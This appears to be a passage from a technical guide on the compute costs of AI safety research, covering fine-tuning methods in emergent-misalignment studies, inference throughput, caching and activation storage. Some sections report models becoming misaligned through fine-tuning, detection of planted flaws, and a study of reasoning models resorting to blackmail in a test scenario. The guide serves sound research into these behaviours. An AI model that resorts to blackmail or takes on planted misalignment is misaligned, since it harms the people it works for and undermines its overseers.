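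The pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank and found that trait transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as rank increased.

The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning has been harder to remove. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tried full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with AdamW, a standard version of the Adam optimizer, and found no transfer at any of eight learning rates. Plain gradient descent, a simpler optimizer, did transfer the trait, though less strongly than with adapters. The paper also cites work by Feng in which full fine-tuning transferred the trait with far more data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students also produced cats more often than the original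 model.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper overstates the difference they found, but that difference is partly real. The gap on insecure code is probably partly real too. Trying several learning rates did not close it, but it may not hold for other models, optimizers or amounts of data. Training settings can matter just as much within a single method. On models available only through a company's fine-tuning service, Schreiber and Goldstein removed 76.5% of the emergent misalignment by lowering the learning rate, while keeping 97.7% of the performance on the training task.

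### Which studies are exposed

A difference between adapter training and full fine-tuning would most affect studies that use adapters to make claims about the effects of fine-tuning in general. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which studies emergent and subliminal misalignment, used a rank-32 adapter for every fine-tuning run, and each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU. The results are directly relevant to the many people who fine-tune with adapters, but a developer who updates every weight might not see the same effects.

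Using adapters could also affect the results of studies on whether misalignment persists after further training. In the same paper's realignment experiments, the researchers merged a misaligned adapter into the model and trained a new adapter on good examples. Misalignment that survives this procedure might not survive full fine-tuning. The merging also resembles the six-task experiment in which adapter training caused more forgetting, so a loss of other abilities could come from the procedure.

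In detection studies, a tool that searches weights for a planted flaw might detect only the marks of adapter training, and then miss the same flaw after full fine-tuning. The control models should at least have harmless adapters of the same rank, trained with the same settings, so that the tool can't succeed just by distinguishing adapted models from untouched ones.

The choice between adapter training and full fine-tuning matters less when the fine-tuned model is only used to test something else. For example, a researcher comparing two judges on the same set of misaligned answers doesn't need to know whether full fine-tuning would have produced those answers equally often.

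### Cheap checks

The cheapest check is to repeat the experiment at several adapter ranks. For the 8B example, a researcher could train at ranks 1, 8, 32 and 128 with three learning rates each, then keep the model with the lowest held-out loss at each rank. The twelve training runs cost about $14 at the earlier prices, and sampling and judging 800 answers from each of the four chosen models costs about $17. If misalignment falls toward zero as the rank rises, full fine-tuning may not produce it at all. If misalignment stays about the same across ranks, that is encouraging, but it can't rule out a difference, because even rank-256 adapters can leave intruder dimensions that full fine-tuning doesn't.

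Running full fine-tuning on one model is more informative. For the 8B model, the researcher can try three learning rates, then train three seeds each of the harmful condition and the control at the best rate. This takes eight runs on two H100s and costs about $45, including sampling and judging. A researcher with only one 80 GB GPU can use a 4B model, which needs 64 GB of memory before activations.

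A small model has to show the effect with an adapter before it can be used to compare the two methods. A group that checked Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code result on a 7B model would have found little misalignment with either method and might have wrongly concluded that the methods give the same results. Harmful medical advice is a better test at that size, since full fine-tuning on it led a 7B model to give about 24% misaligned answers.

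The two methods should also reach a similar held-out loss on the narrow task before the researcher compares their side effects. Training both for the same number of steps doesn't guarantee this. Reporting how many answers were coherent prose also helps, because a model that replies in code can otherwise look safer than it is.

In a persistence study, full fine-tuning is most useful for trying to remove the flaw. The researcher can plant the flaw with an adapter, merge the adapter into the weights, and then train all the weights on clean data. If the flaw survives adapter training but not full fine-tuning, the paper should claim only that the flaw persists through adapter training.

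## Sampling large numbers of answers on your own GPUs

Comparing seeds, precisions or training methods takes hundreds of answers from each model. An H100 running Llama 3.1 8B can write about 100 tokens per second or more than 10,000, depending on how many answers it generates at once. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured 107 tokens per second when sending one question at a time to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM Inference Engines* (Dilmegani) measured 12,553 tokens per second when submitting 1,000 questions together, also using vLLM on an H100.

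The second test was so much faster because all the answers in a batch share each read of the model's weights.

### How many answers fit on one card

The KV cache limits how many answers the GPU can work on together. Attention in each layer has several key-value heads, and each head stores two vectors per token, a key that later tokens compare themselves with and a value that they read from. The cache for one token therefore takes up

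layers × key-value heads × head size × 2 × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of size 128. Storing their keys and values at 2 bytes per number takes 131,072 bytes (128 KiB) per token.

The weights take 16 GB of an 80 GB card. If the software needs another 8 GB, 56 GB remain for the cache, enough for about 430 answers of 1,000 tokens each. But Dilmegani had to leave 20% of the card free to avoid crashes, which would reduce the number to about 370.

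In a running batch, some answers have just started and others are nearly finished, so the average answer is only half its final length. About 850 can then run together. At each step, the GPU reads the weights once and every answer's own cache, which gives an upper bound on speed:

tokens per second ≤ answers × bandwidth ÷ (weights + answers × cache per answer)

| Answers at once | Memory read per step | Time per step | Upper bound, tokens per second |
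|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 210 |
| 32 | 18 GB | 5.4 ms | 5,900 |
| 256 | 33 GB | 9.8 ms | 26,000 |
| 850 | 72 GB | 21 ms | 40,000 |

Generating 32 answers at once makes each step barely longer than generating one. At 850 answers, the GPU spends most of each step reading caches, so a larger card would add little speed unless it also had more bandwidth. When answers are 10,000 tokens long, this happens with far fewer answers. Only about 85 half-finished answers fit in memory, and the upper bound on speed drops to 4,000 tokens per second.

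A smaller model also speeds up sampling less than you might expect from its size. Qwen3-0.6B has about a thirteenth of the parameters of an 8B model, but its 28 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128 need nearly as much cache per token. With 850 answers at once, its maximum speed is about 57,000 tokens per second, compared with 40,000 for the 8B model.

### What an inference engine does

vLLM and its competitor SGLang are inference engines, programs that schedule the GPU's work and manage its memory while a model generates text. They use several techniques, and not all of them help a researcher who wants many answers and doesn't mind when each one arrives.

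Continuous batching helps the most. A simple script generates a fixed batch and waits for the longest answer before starting the next batch. If 256 answers average 200 tokens and the longest runs to 1,000, an average of 80% of the places in the batch are empty during the run. An engine with continuous batching starts a new answer in each place as soon as the old one finishes. To benefit, the researcher should submit all the prompts together instead of in groups.

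Paged memory lets more answers run at once. Older software reserved enough cache for the longest answer it allowed. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, each answer would occupy more than 1 GB from the start, and only 52 would fit in the 56 GB. A paged engine allocates memory in small blocks, often 16 tokens each, as the answer grows. According to Laurent's *Hosted AI APIs vs Self-Hosted Models* (2026), the vLLM paper that introduced this technique reported two to four times the throughput of earlier systems.

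With prefix reuse, the engine processes a shared opening once and stores one copy of its cache. Suppose 16,000 prompts begin with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. Processing those instructions separately for each prompt would take an H100 about 20 minutes at 40% utilization, and storing them separately would reduce the number of full-length answers that fit from about 430 to 140. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026), prefix reuse with ten different 200-token openings cut the cost per token by 20% to 22% on a fully loaded GPU. The match has to start at the first token, so anything that varies, such as a question number, should come after the shared text.

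Speculative decoding mainly shortens the wait for a single answer. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one read of its weights. The checking rule leaves the large model's probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. If the draft model guesses four tokens and each has a 70% chance of passing, each read yields 2.8 tokens per answer on average instead of one. But with 850 answers at once, the large model processes 4,250 tokens per step. The arithmetic alone takes 69 milliseconds, versus 21 for an ordinary step, and the upper bound falls from 40,000 tokens per second to about 34,000. Speculative decoding can still help at the end of a job, when only a few long answers remain.

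Serving many adapters from one base model is especially useful for studies with several seeds and conditions. The engine loads the 8B model once, adds the twenty adapters from the example study (3.5 GB in total), and applies the right one to each answer, even within a single batch. The earlier budget allowed five minutes of startup time for each of the twenty models, which accounts for most of its two hours of sampling. Starting the software only once reduces the job to about 16 minutes, or $1 instead of $7. The adapters slow generation somewhat, so the real saving is a little smaller.

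### Measured speeds

Dilmegani's prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and the answers averaged about 150 tokens. Patil used random 512-token prompts and 256-token answers. The table shows their highest measured speeds on one GPU.

| Model | GPU | Precision | Engine | Output tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 16-bit | SGLang | 16,215 | Dilmegani |
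| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 16-bit | vLLM | 12,553 | Dilmegani |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 NVL | 16-bit | vLLM | 6,238 | Patil |
| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 NVL | 8-bit | vLLM | 8,155 | Patil |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H100 NVL | 16-bit | vLLM | 5,319 | Patil |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H100 NVL | 8-bit | vLLM | 9,271 | Patil |

The two vLLM results for the same 16-bit model differ by a factor of two, even though the H100 NVL has more bandwidth than the standard H100. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the GPU in Patil's test processed two prompt tokens for every token it generated. A short pilot with the study's own prompts gives a more reliable estimate than any published figure.

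Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. At 8 bits it was faster than the 8B model, so a researcher can sometimes move to a larger model without paying more for sampling. In Patil's results on the older A100, however, 8-bit weights made the Llama model's tokens 17% more expensive, because the A100 can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic directly.

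Newer hardware and software are faster still. NVIDIA lists a record of 18,370 tokens per second per GPU for Llama 3.1 8B in the September 2025 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. In the next round, Lambda got up to 9% more throughput from the same B200 hardware just by updating the software.

Some advertised speeds count prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. The vLLM team (2026) reported 25,000 tokens per second per GPU for a 397B model on NVIDIA's GB200 system. The test used about eight prompt tokens for every answer token, so each GPU generated only about 2,800 answer tokens per second.

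Consumer cards can be better value for very small models. In *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, Dborin compared one H100 with four RTX 4090s that cost the same per hour. Running Qwen3-0.6B, the four cards generated 23,600 tokens per second and the H100 13,800. The advantage probably disappears for an 8B model at 16 bits, because its weights leave only about 5 GB for the cache on each 24 GB card. By the formula above, the four cards together could generate at most about 15,000 tokens per second, compared with 40,000 for the H100.

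### When an API is cheaper

The cost of a million output tokens on a rented GPU is

hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × output tokens per second)

At $3.53 an hour, a million tokens cost $0.08 with Dilmegani's vLLM speed, $0.16 with Patil's 16-bit speed, and $9.16 if you generate one answer at a time.

Companies that run open models for customers usually charge for prompts as well as outputs. GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, puts the low end of prices for such models at $0.10 to $0.20 per million tokens. With Patil's mix of two prompt tokens per output token, the $0.20 price comes to $0.60 per million output tokens, including prompts. OpenAI's cheapest model in Laurent's September survey, GPT-5.6 Luna, costs $0.20 per million prompt tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, which comes to $1.60 with the same mix. Many providers take 50% off for batch jobs that can wait, often up to a day.

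Renting a GPU is cheaper than using an API only if the GPU is busy enough. The break-even point is the share of full throughput that the GPU has to average over all the hours the researcher pays for. It equals the GPU's cost per token at full speed divided by the API's cost per token. This table gives the break-even points using Patil's 16-bit speed.

| API | Cost per million output tokens | Break-even | Cost with batch discount | Break-even |
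|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model at $0.10 | $0.30 | 52% | $0.15 | over 100% |
| Open model at $0.20 | $0.60 | 26% | $0.30 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.60 | 10% | $0.80 | 20% |

A low throughput estimate can make renting a GPU look far too expensive. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) calculates that an A100 rented all month at $3.07 an hour would have to process 3.7 billion tokens to match an API price of $0.60 per million, but its measured capacity was only 288 million. That capacity assumes about 160 tokens per second, close to the speed of a GPU handling one conversation at a time. Patil's A100 results imply about 2,900 output tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, which would cost $0.29 per million at the same rental price.

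Idle time is a more realistic problem. When Patil sent the H100 one request per second, each token cost 24 times as much as at full load. A research job can avoid this because all the prompts exist in advance, but only if the researcher stops renting the GPU when the job ends. At 12,553 tokens per second, the 3.2 million answer tokens in the example study take about four minutes to generate. If the researcher rents the GPU for an eight-hour day to generate them, the tokens cost almost $9 per million.

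Setup also takes time, and half an hour of it on a rented H100 costs about $1.80. If an API offers an open model at $0.20 per million tokens, a researcher would need to generate about four million output tokens on the GPU to recover that, and far more to pay for an hour of their own work. An API is therefore the sensible choice for a few thousand answers from a standard model. A researcher who needs the model's activations, or who has already rented a GPU to train an adapter, may as well sample there too.

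For the judge, a prompt-caching discount can save more than a batch discount. Laurent lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million prompt tokens, $0.20 for prompt tokens already in the provider's cache, and $10 for output. Suppose the judge reads 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions and a 200-token answer, then writes 10 tokens. Scoring 16,000 answers would cost $72 at full price, $36 with a batch discount, and about $14 if the instructions were almost always in the cache.

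### Why sampling dominates some studies

In reinforcement learning, each update has to wait for the longest answer. A step with 32 problems and 8 answers each produces 256 answers. If they average 1,000 tokens, an H100 can train an adapter for the 8B model on all of them in about 21 seconds at 40% utilization. But if the longest answer runs to 8,000 tokens, the GPU has to read the weights once per token to generate it, which takes at least 38 seconds, or 75 seconds at the speed that Pape and colleagues measured for a single answer. Most of the other answers finish earlier, so the batch is nearly empty for much of that time. Sampling therefore takes about two to four times as long as the update.

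In studies of rare behavior, the amount of training stays the same, but the number of answers needed grows as the behavior becomes rarer. To see about ten cases of something that happens once in 10,000 answers, a researcher needs 100,000 answers. If each answer is 200 tokens long, an H100 can generate them in 27 minutes with large batches, or in 52 hours one at a time. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens before each answer, generation takes about 70 hours and costs almost $250, even at the upper bound of 4,000 tokens per second. Training the adapter takes less than half an hour in either case. Judging 100,000 answers at the earlier price of $5 per million tokens would cost another $500, so a researcher can save money by first discarding obviously harmless answers with a cheaper check.

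### Chat templates and hidden settings

The software running a chat model has to put the conversation into a fixed format, called a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends. A model trained with one template can behave differently with another, and using the wrong one rarely produces an error message.

Pape and colleagues ran five open models in five inference engines and, as a reference, in Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same and always chose the most likely token. For one 7B reasoning model, the score on the GSM8K math problems ranged from 61.9% to 78.5% depending on the software, and its rate of harmful compliance on a set of jailbreak prompts differed by 8.9 points. A safety researcher could easily mistake a difference that large for an effect of training.

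Most of the largest differences came from settings that the researchers hadn't chosen. Ollama, a program popular on personal computers, added an extra token at the start of each prompt. Removing it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by 8.3 points. Ollama also penalized repeated words by default, and turning this off raised the 7B reasoning model's score by 11.7 points.

A researcher can catch template errors by printing the exact tokens the engine receives and comparing them with those used in training. Dates need checking too, because some templates insert the current date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that changing the date in the prompt moved Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a knowledge test slightly more than changing the batch size from 1 to 128. Using the same date for every run prevents a control model sampled on Monday from getting a different prompt than a fine-tuned model sampled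 on Tuesday.

Few papers give readers enough information to check for these problems. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, and only 36% of them named the engine. A paper should report the engine, its version and all sampling settings.

### Truncated answers

Every engine stops an answer at a maximum length. If a reasoning model reaches the limit before it gives its final answer, the judge may label the truncated text safe because it contains nothing harmful. This biases a comparison between conditions if the model writes more in one than in another.

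Engines record why each answer ended, so truncated answers are easy to count. Suppose 24 of 800 answers are harmful and another 80 hit the length limit. The true rate could be between 3%, if none of the truncated answers would have turned harmful, and 13%, if all of them would have. It is best to let the truncated answers continue with a higher limit. Dropping them is risky because long answers may differ from short ones.

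### Answers that depend on the batch

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always chooses the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) sampled 1,000 descriptions of the physicist Richard Feynman from Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

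The cause is rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, so adding 4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. GPU software splits long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the chip busy, so the order of addition depends on how many other answers the GPU is generating at the same time. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model outputs, and every later token is then based on different text.

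Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main calculations to always add numbers in the same order, which made all 1,000 answers identical. In a test with an 8B model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown has since shrunk. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that its fixed-order method slows matrix multiplication by 2% to 9% on data-center GPUs, in batches of 32. However, in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for a reproducible answer forced the whole batch through slower code and reduced throughput by 56%.

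Fast mode is good enough for most safety studies. When a researcher samples at random to estimate how often a model misbehaves, batch effects mostly add a little noise to the existing random variation. In *Dating the Model*, changing the batch size gave a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.61% of the mean. All conditions in an experiment should still run with the same engine and similar batch sizes. Reproducible mode is worth the slowdown when a researcher needs to replay a particular answer or test whether a small change to a prompt changed the model's response.

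Reproducible mode also needs testing. *Vosti* (2026) found that in both vLLM and SGLang, the attention calculations for one answer can still depend on which other answers are in its batch. A simple test is to run a few prompts alone, then in a large batch, and compare the outputs.

### Mismatched engines in reinforcement learning

Small numerical differences can cause bigger problems in reinforcement learning, which usually samples answers with a fast engine such as vLLM and computes updates with separate training software. Even with identical weights, the two programs give each token slightly different probabilities. The answers therefore come, in effect, from a slightly different model than the one being trained, which violates an assumption of the standard update.

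The differences can add up over a long answer. In most of the engines that Pape and colleagues tested, the logarithm of a token's probability typically differed from the reference by less than 0.01. If errors of 0.01 were independent across 4,000 tokens, they would add up to about 0.63, enough to change the probability of the whole answer by a factor of nearly two.

Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8B Qwen model on math problems to test the effect of a mismatch between the token probabilities computed by the sampling engine and the training software. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through the run. Training went smoothly once the researchers added importance weighting, which multiplies each token's update by the training software's probability divided by the sampling engine's. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.45 and the sampling engine gave it 0.50,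 the weight is 0.9. Training was also smooth without the correction when both programs computed identical probabilities.

A small group should normally use importance weighting, because making the two programs match exactly takes much more engineering. It also helps to record the average gap between the two sets of probabilities at every step. Sampling from a quantized copy of the model, a common way to save time, widens the gap. If a model's behavior changes suddenly during training and the gap jumps at about the same step, the researcher should rule out a numerical problem before concluding that the reward caused the change.

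## Storing and reusing intermediate results

An H100 can generate the example study's 16,000 answers in a few minutes, but the researcher will probably analyze them many times. The researcher may find a mistake in the judge's instructions, or want to look at the model's activations after a surprising result. If one script does everything from loading the model to drawing the graphs, each change means rerunning the whole experiment. It is better to split the work into stages (training, sampling, reading activations, judging and analysis) and save each stage's output. After a change, the researcher reruns only the stages that depend on it, and the last stages often don't need a GPU.

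### Activations for probes

Activations from Llama 3.1 8B take up about 8 KB per token per layer, so storing them for the example study's 3.2 million answer tokens takes 26 GB per layer.

Recomputing activations is cheap if you do it only once. At 40% utilization, an H100 running an 8B model processes about 25,000 tokens per second, so it can get through all the answers in about two minutes for 13 cents. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, paid just under $10 a month to store 414 GB of datasets and activations. At that rate, storing one layer of activations for the example costs about 60 cents a month, nearly five times as much as recomputing them once.

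Training a probe, however, requires many passes over the same activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, making 1,000 passes over the training data. Recomputing the activations for the example's answers on each of 1,000 passes would take 36 hours and cost $127 for a single probe.

Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations for probes that use a single layer. Because they stored them, they needed large machines only to run Gemini, and could train the probes on small ones and evaluate them on ordinary processors. They contrast this with earlier work on multi-layer probes, which recommended recomputing activations because storage and loading time grow with the number of layers. Very long texts cause a similar problem. Training on them cost more than ten times as much,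 partly because the activations no longer fit in memory.

A researcher can save far more space by keeping one vector per answer, either the average over all tokens or the vector at the last token. The 16,000 answers then take 131 MB per layer, or 4.2 GB for all 32 layers. But this limits which probes the researcher can train later. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, probes that used only the last token consistently did poorly, while averaging was among the best methods. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over a long text can dilute a short harmful passage with the rest of the text.

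A sensible compromise is to store activations averaged across tokens for every layer, use them to find the most informative layer, and then store every token's activations for that layer alone. The researcher should also keep the exact input token IDs, which take up only 4 bytes per token and allow anyone who has the model to recompute the activations.

### Activations for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions that stand for features, needs much more data than a probe, often billions of tokens. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 autoencoders and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (more than 20 million GB). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

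At a small group's prices, though, recomputing activations can cost less than storing them. Activations for 1.28 billion tokens from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B take up 10.5 TB, which would cost about $250 a month to store at McKenzie and colleagues' rate. An H100 could recompute them in 14 hours for $51. The software library *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders* therefore stores no activations and computes them during training, which makes it slower to try several settings on the same data.

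A disk must deliver about 200 MB per second just to match the rate at which an H100 can recompute one layer's activations. Training an autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required more than 1 GiB per second.

A third option is to store a small set of activations and train the sparse autoencoder on it repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by varying the number of different activations while keeping the total amount of training fixed. With a dictionary of about 16,000 directions and 1.28 billion training examples, replaying 20 million activations 64 times worked nearly as well as using a fresh activation for every example. The autoencoder's explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces) was within 0.005 of the best result. Replaying activations cut storage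 from 10.5 TB to 164 GB, which an H100 can generate in under 15 minutes.

Larger dictionaries need a greater variety of activations. One with about 128,000 directions needed 160 million activations, or 1.3 TB. Koriagin and colleagues ran each setting only once. Some measures of interpretability leveled off later than explained variance did, although the differences were small.

Replay can't teach the autoencoder about something that never appears in the stored set. If a feature occurs in a fraction p of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a set of U tokens contains no example is

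(1 − p)^U

If a feature occurs once in 10 million tokens, a set of 20 million tokens contains two examples on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. Such a feature barely affects explained variance, so the score can be good even when the set has no examples of it. A safety researcher looking for features tied to a rare behavior should supplement the stored set with text that shows the behavior.

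### Generated answers

The 16,000 answers take up only about 15 MB, so the researcher should save all of them in full, including any reasoning, along with each answer's prompt, its settings and the reason generation stopped. The judge's scores are worth saving too, since they cost more than the answers did.

Scoring the same answers with two judges also gives a more precise comparison. Suppose each judge marks about 3% of 800 answers as harmful. The difference between their rates has a standard error of 0.85 percentage points if they score different samples, but 0.35 if they score the same answers and disagree on eight of them.

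Stored answers can also help explain a model's decisions. A researcher can cut an answer off partway, have the model continue from that point many times, and see how often each outcome follows. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used this method on four reasoning models in a scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. For each model, they took 20 stored reasoning texts that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. They measured a sentence's effect by comparing the outcomes when it was kept with those when the model wrote something different in its place.

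Models often reintroduced an idea after it was removed, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it no longer appeared. Removing statements about self-preservation this way had almost no effect on the final decision, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect. Someone who read only the original reasoning could easily have concluded that the models resorted to blackmail to protect themselves.

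This kind of study is affordable for an 8B model. For a text with 50 sentences of 20 tokens, sampling 100 continuations from each sentence generates about 2.5 million tokens. At Dilmegani's vLLM speed, an H100 can generate the continuations for twenty such texts in a little over an hour, at a cost of about $4 before judging. In another experiment, on how Qwen3-8B evaluates résumés, Macar and colleagues sampled only one continuation per sentence but used 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé, then averaged over groups of sentences with similar meanings.

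*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a test that needs even less compute, generating only a few new tokens each time. The test cuts the reasoning short, adds a phrase that prompts the model for its final answer, and checks whether small changes to the numbers in a step alter that answer. However, it measures what the model would answer at that point, which may differ from its answer after it finishes reasoning.

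### Teacher probabilities

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to every possible next token. If the training text is fixed, the teacher can process it once and the researcher can reuse the stored probabilities for several students. However, these probabilities take up a lot of storage, because with Llama 3's vocabulary there are about 128,000 of them for each position in the text. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for a trillion tokens at 128 petabytes, which works out to one byte per probability.

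The table gives the storage needed when Llama 3.1 8B is the teacher, assuming 2 bytes per number and 4 more bytes to identify each token in a partial list.

| What the researcher stores | Per token of text | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 257 KB | 257 GB |
| Final hidden state | 8.2 KB | 8.2 GB |
| 256 most likely tokens | 1.5 KB | 1.5 GB |
| 50 most likely tokens | 0.3 KB | 0.3 GB |
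| 12 sampled tokens | 0.07 KB | 0.07 GB |

Most groups store the teacher's probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which biases the student. Suppose the teacher gives its top three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Rescaling the three to add up to 1 gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. A student trained on these targets becomes overconfident in the top tokens and learns to give every other token a probability of zero.

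Some software avoids this by rescaling the student's probabilities for the same three tokens before comparing them. But a student that gives them 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 then gets a perfect score, even though it puts 0.60 on the rest of the vocabulary instead of 0.20. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) proved in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that this kind of training provides no gradient for correcting the total probability outside the list. In one experiment with lists of 256 tokens, the teacher put 2.2% of its probability outside the list and the student ended up with 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the full distribution. Adding the usual next-token training reduced the 7.8% to 5.4%.

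Storing only the teacher's most likely tokens can leave a student worse off than training without a teacher. When Anshumann and colleagues trained a 300M-parameter student, its loss was 2.81 with ordinary training, 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution, and 2.87 with only the top 12 tokens at each position. They fixed this by drawing tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities and storing how often each one came up. An unlikely token is missing from most positions but appears in some, so the targets are correct on average. With about 12 distinct tokens stored per position, the student reached the same 2.75 loss as with the full distribution.

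Truncation doesn't always matter this much. Khanbayov and Kurban found that with fixed text, the choice of teacher and student had a larger effect than the length of the list. They also found that with two Qwen3 teachers, the top 1,024 tokens worked slightly better than the full distribution. But a researcher studying rare behavior is often interested in the unlikely tokens that a list omits.

If the teacher is an open-weight model, storing its final hidden state is the safest choice, because multiplying this vector by the model's output matrix recovers the full distribution. This takes about a fifteenth of the arithmetic of running an 8B teacher again.

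### Public artifacts

A group can also reuse results that others have paid for. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% as much compute as GPT-3's training to produce the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which would take roughly 44,000 H100-hours and cost about $155,000 at $3.53 an hour. Anyone can download these autoencoders, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270M to 27B. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends using the autoencoders with about 262,000 directions, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time, to find features linked to a behavior.

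These autoencoders were trained on activations from particular models and may reconstruct a fine-tuned copy's activations less accurately. A group that wants to use one on its own fine-tuned copy should first check that it reconstructs the copy's activations about as well as the original's. Duan's experiments showed that quantizing a model can cause the same problem.

Some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, release checkpoints saved during pretraining. A small group can use them to find when a trait first appeared without pretraining a model itself, which for Olmo 3 7B would cost about $830,000 at the same hourly price. Researchers also publish adapters for model organisms, so others can skip the training and more easily compare detection methods on the same flaw. A released adapter usually comes from a single training run, though, so it gives little evidence of how the flaw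 varies between seeds.

Published transcripts are the cheapest results to reuse, because researchers who apply a new judge or rubric pay only for the judging. They are also the least flexible, because nobody can add a missing control condition if the developer has withdrawn the model.

### What a cache key must contain

A cache saves each result under a key and returns the saved result when the same key comes up again. Software often makes the key by hashing the request, as NVIDIA's evaluation software does. Hashing turns the request into a short code that changes if any part of the request changes. If something affects the result but isn't in the key, the cache can return the wrong result.

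| The key should include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the weights and adapter | A retrained model appears to give its old answers |
| The exact input tokens | Correcting the chat template changes nothing |
| Precision and quantization method | 4-bit and 16-bit answers get mixed |
| Temperature, length limit and other sampling settings | Truncated answers survive after the limit is raised |
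| Engine and version | Differences between engines look like effects of training |
| Repeat number | Eight samples are one answer copied eight times |

Stored activations also need the layer and the exact point within it, and stored scores need the judge's version and instructions.

*Caching*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect evaluation software, lists what goes into the cache key: the model's name and address, the messages, the available tools, the generation settings and the repeat number. This works well for a commercial API. On a group's own server, a new adapter under an old name would still produce the same key, and the cache would return the old adapter's outputs, so each training run needs its own name.

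Tools also differ in how they handle random sampling. Inspect stores a separate answer for each repeat, while the tool described in *Response Cache* never stores random answers. If a cache wrongly returns the same answer for all eight repeats of a prompt, a study of 100 prompts appears to have 800 answers but has only 100 different ones, so its error bars may be almost three times too small.

### Mistakes that reuse makes easier

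Even a good cache key won't reflect a change to the model on a company's servers. UK AISI warns that many API model names are aliases that can later point to a newer version. The cache then keeps returning the old model's answers while new prompts go to the new one. Using a dated model name prevents this. Inspect's cache entries also expire after a week by default, but results for a paper need permanent storage, along with the date of each answer.

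Text from a different model than the one under study can be reused to compare how the two models process the same words, but it is a poor guide to what the studied model does when it writes for itself. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns into a model's reasoning. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and the same model's sentences from other contexts had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had written at that exact point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. A researcher who used only the borrowed sentences would have underestimated how much such thoughts affect the model's behavior.

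The easiest mistake to miss is fitting conclusions to one stored sample. Trying a new rubric on saved answers takes so little compute that a researcher may try twenty and keep the one with the clearest result. If there were no real effect and the twenty tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 64%. Tests on the same answers are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

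Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 seeds. For one design, the seed that did best on validation data had a test loss of 0.086, while the best seed on the test data had a loss of 0.047. Reusing the test set to choose a seed would have biased the reported loss down to little more than half its value.

The researcher can guard against this by setting aside some prompts and training seeds at the start and using their answers only for the final test. Generating a new set of answers at the end also works and costs about $87 for the example study, nearly all of it for the judge. Rerunning the analysis on the saved answers doesn't count as a replication, because it gives the same numbers every time.

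## Cheaper substitutes for the full task, test set or judge

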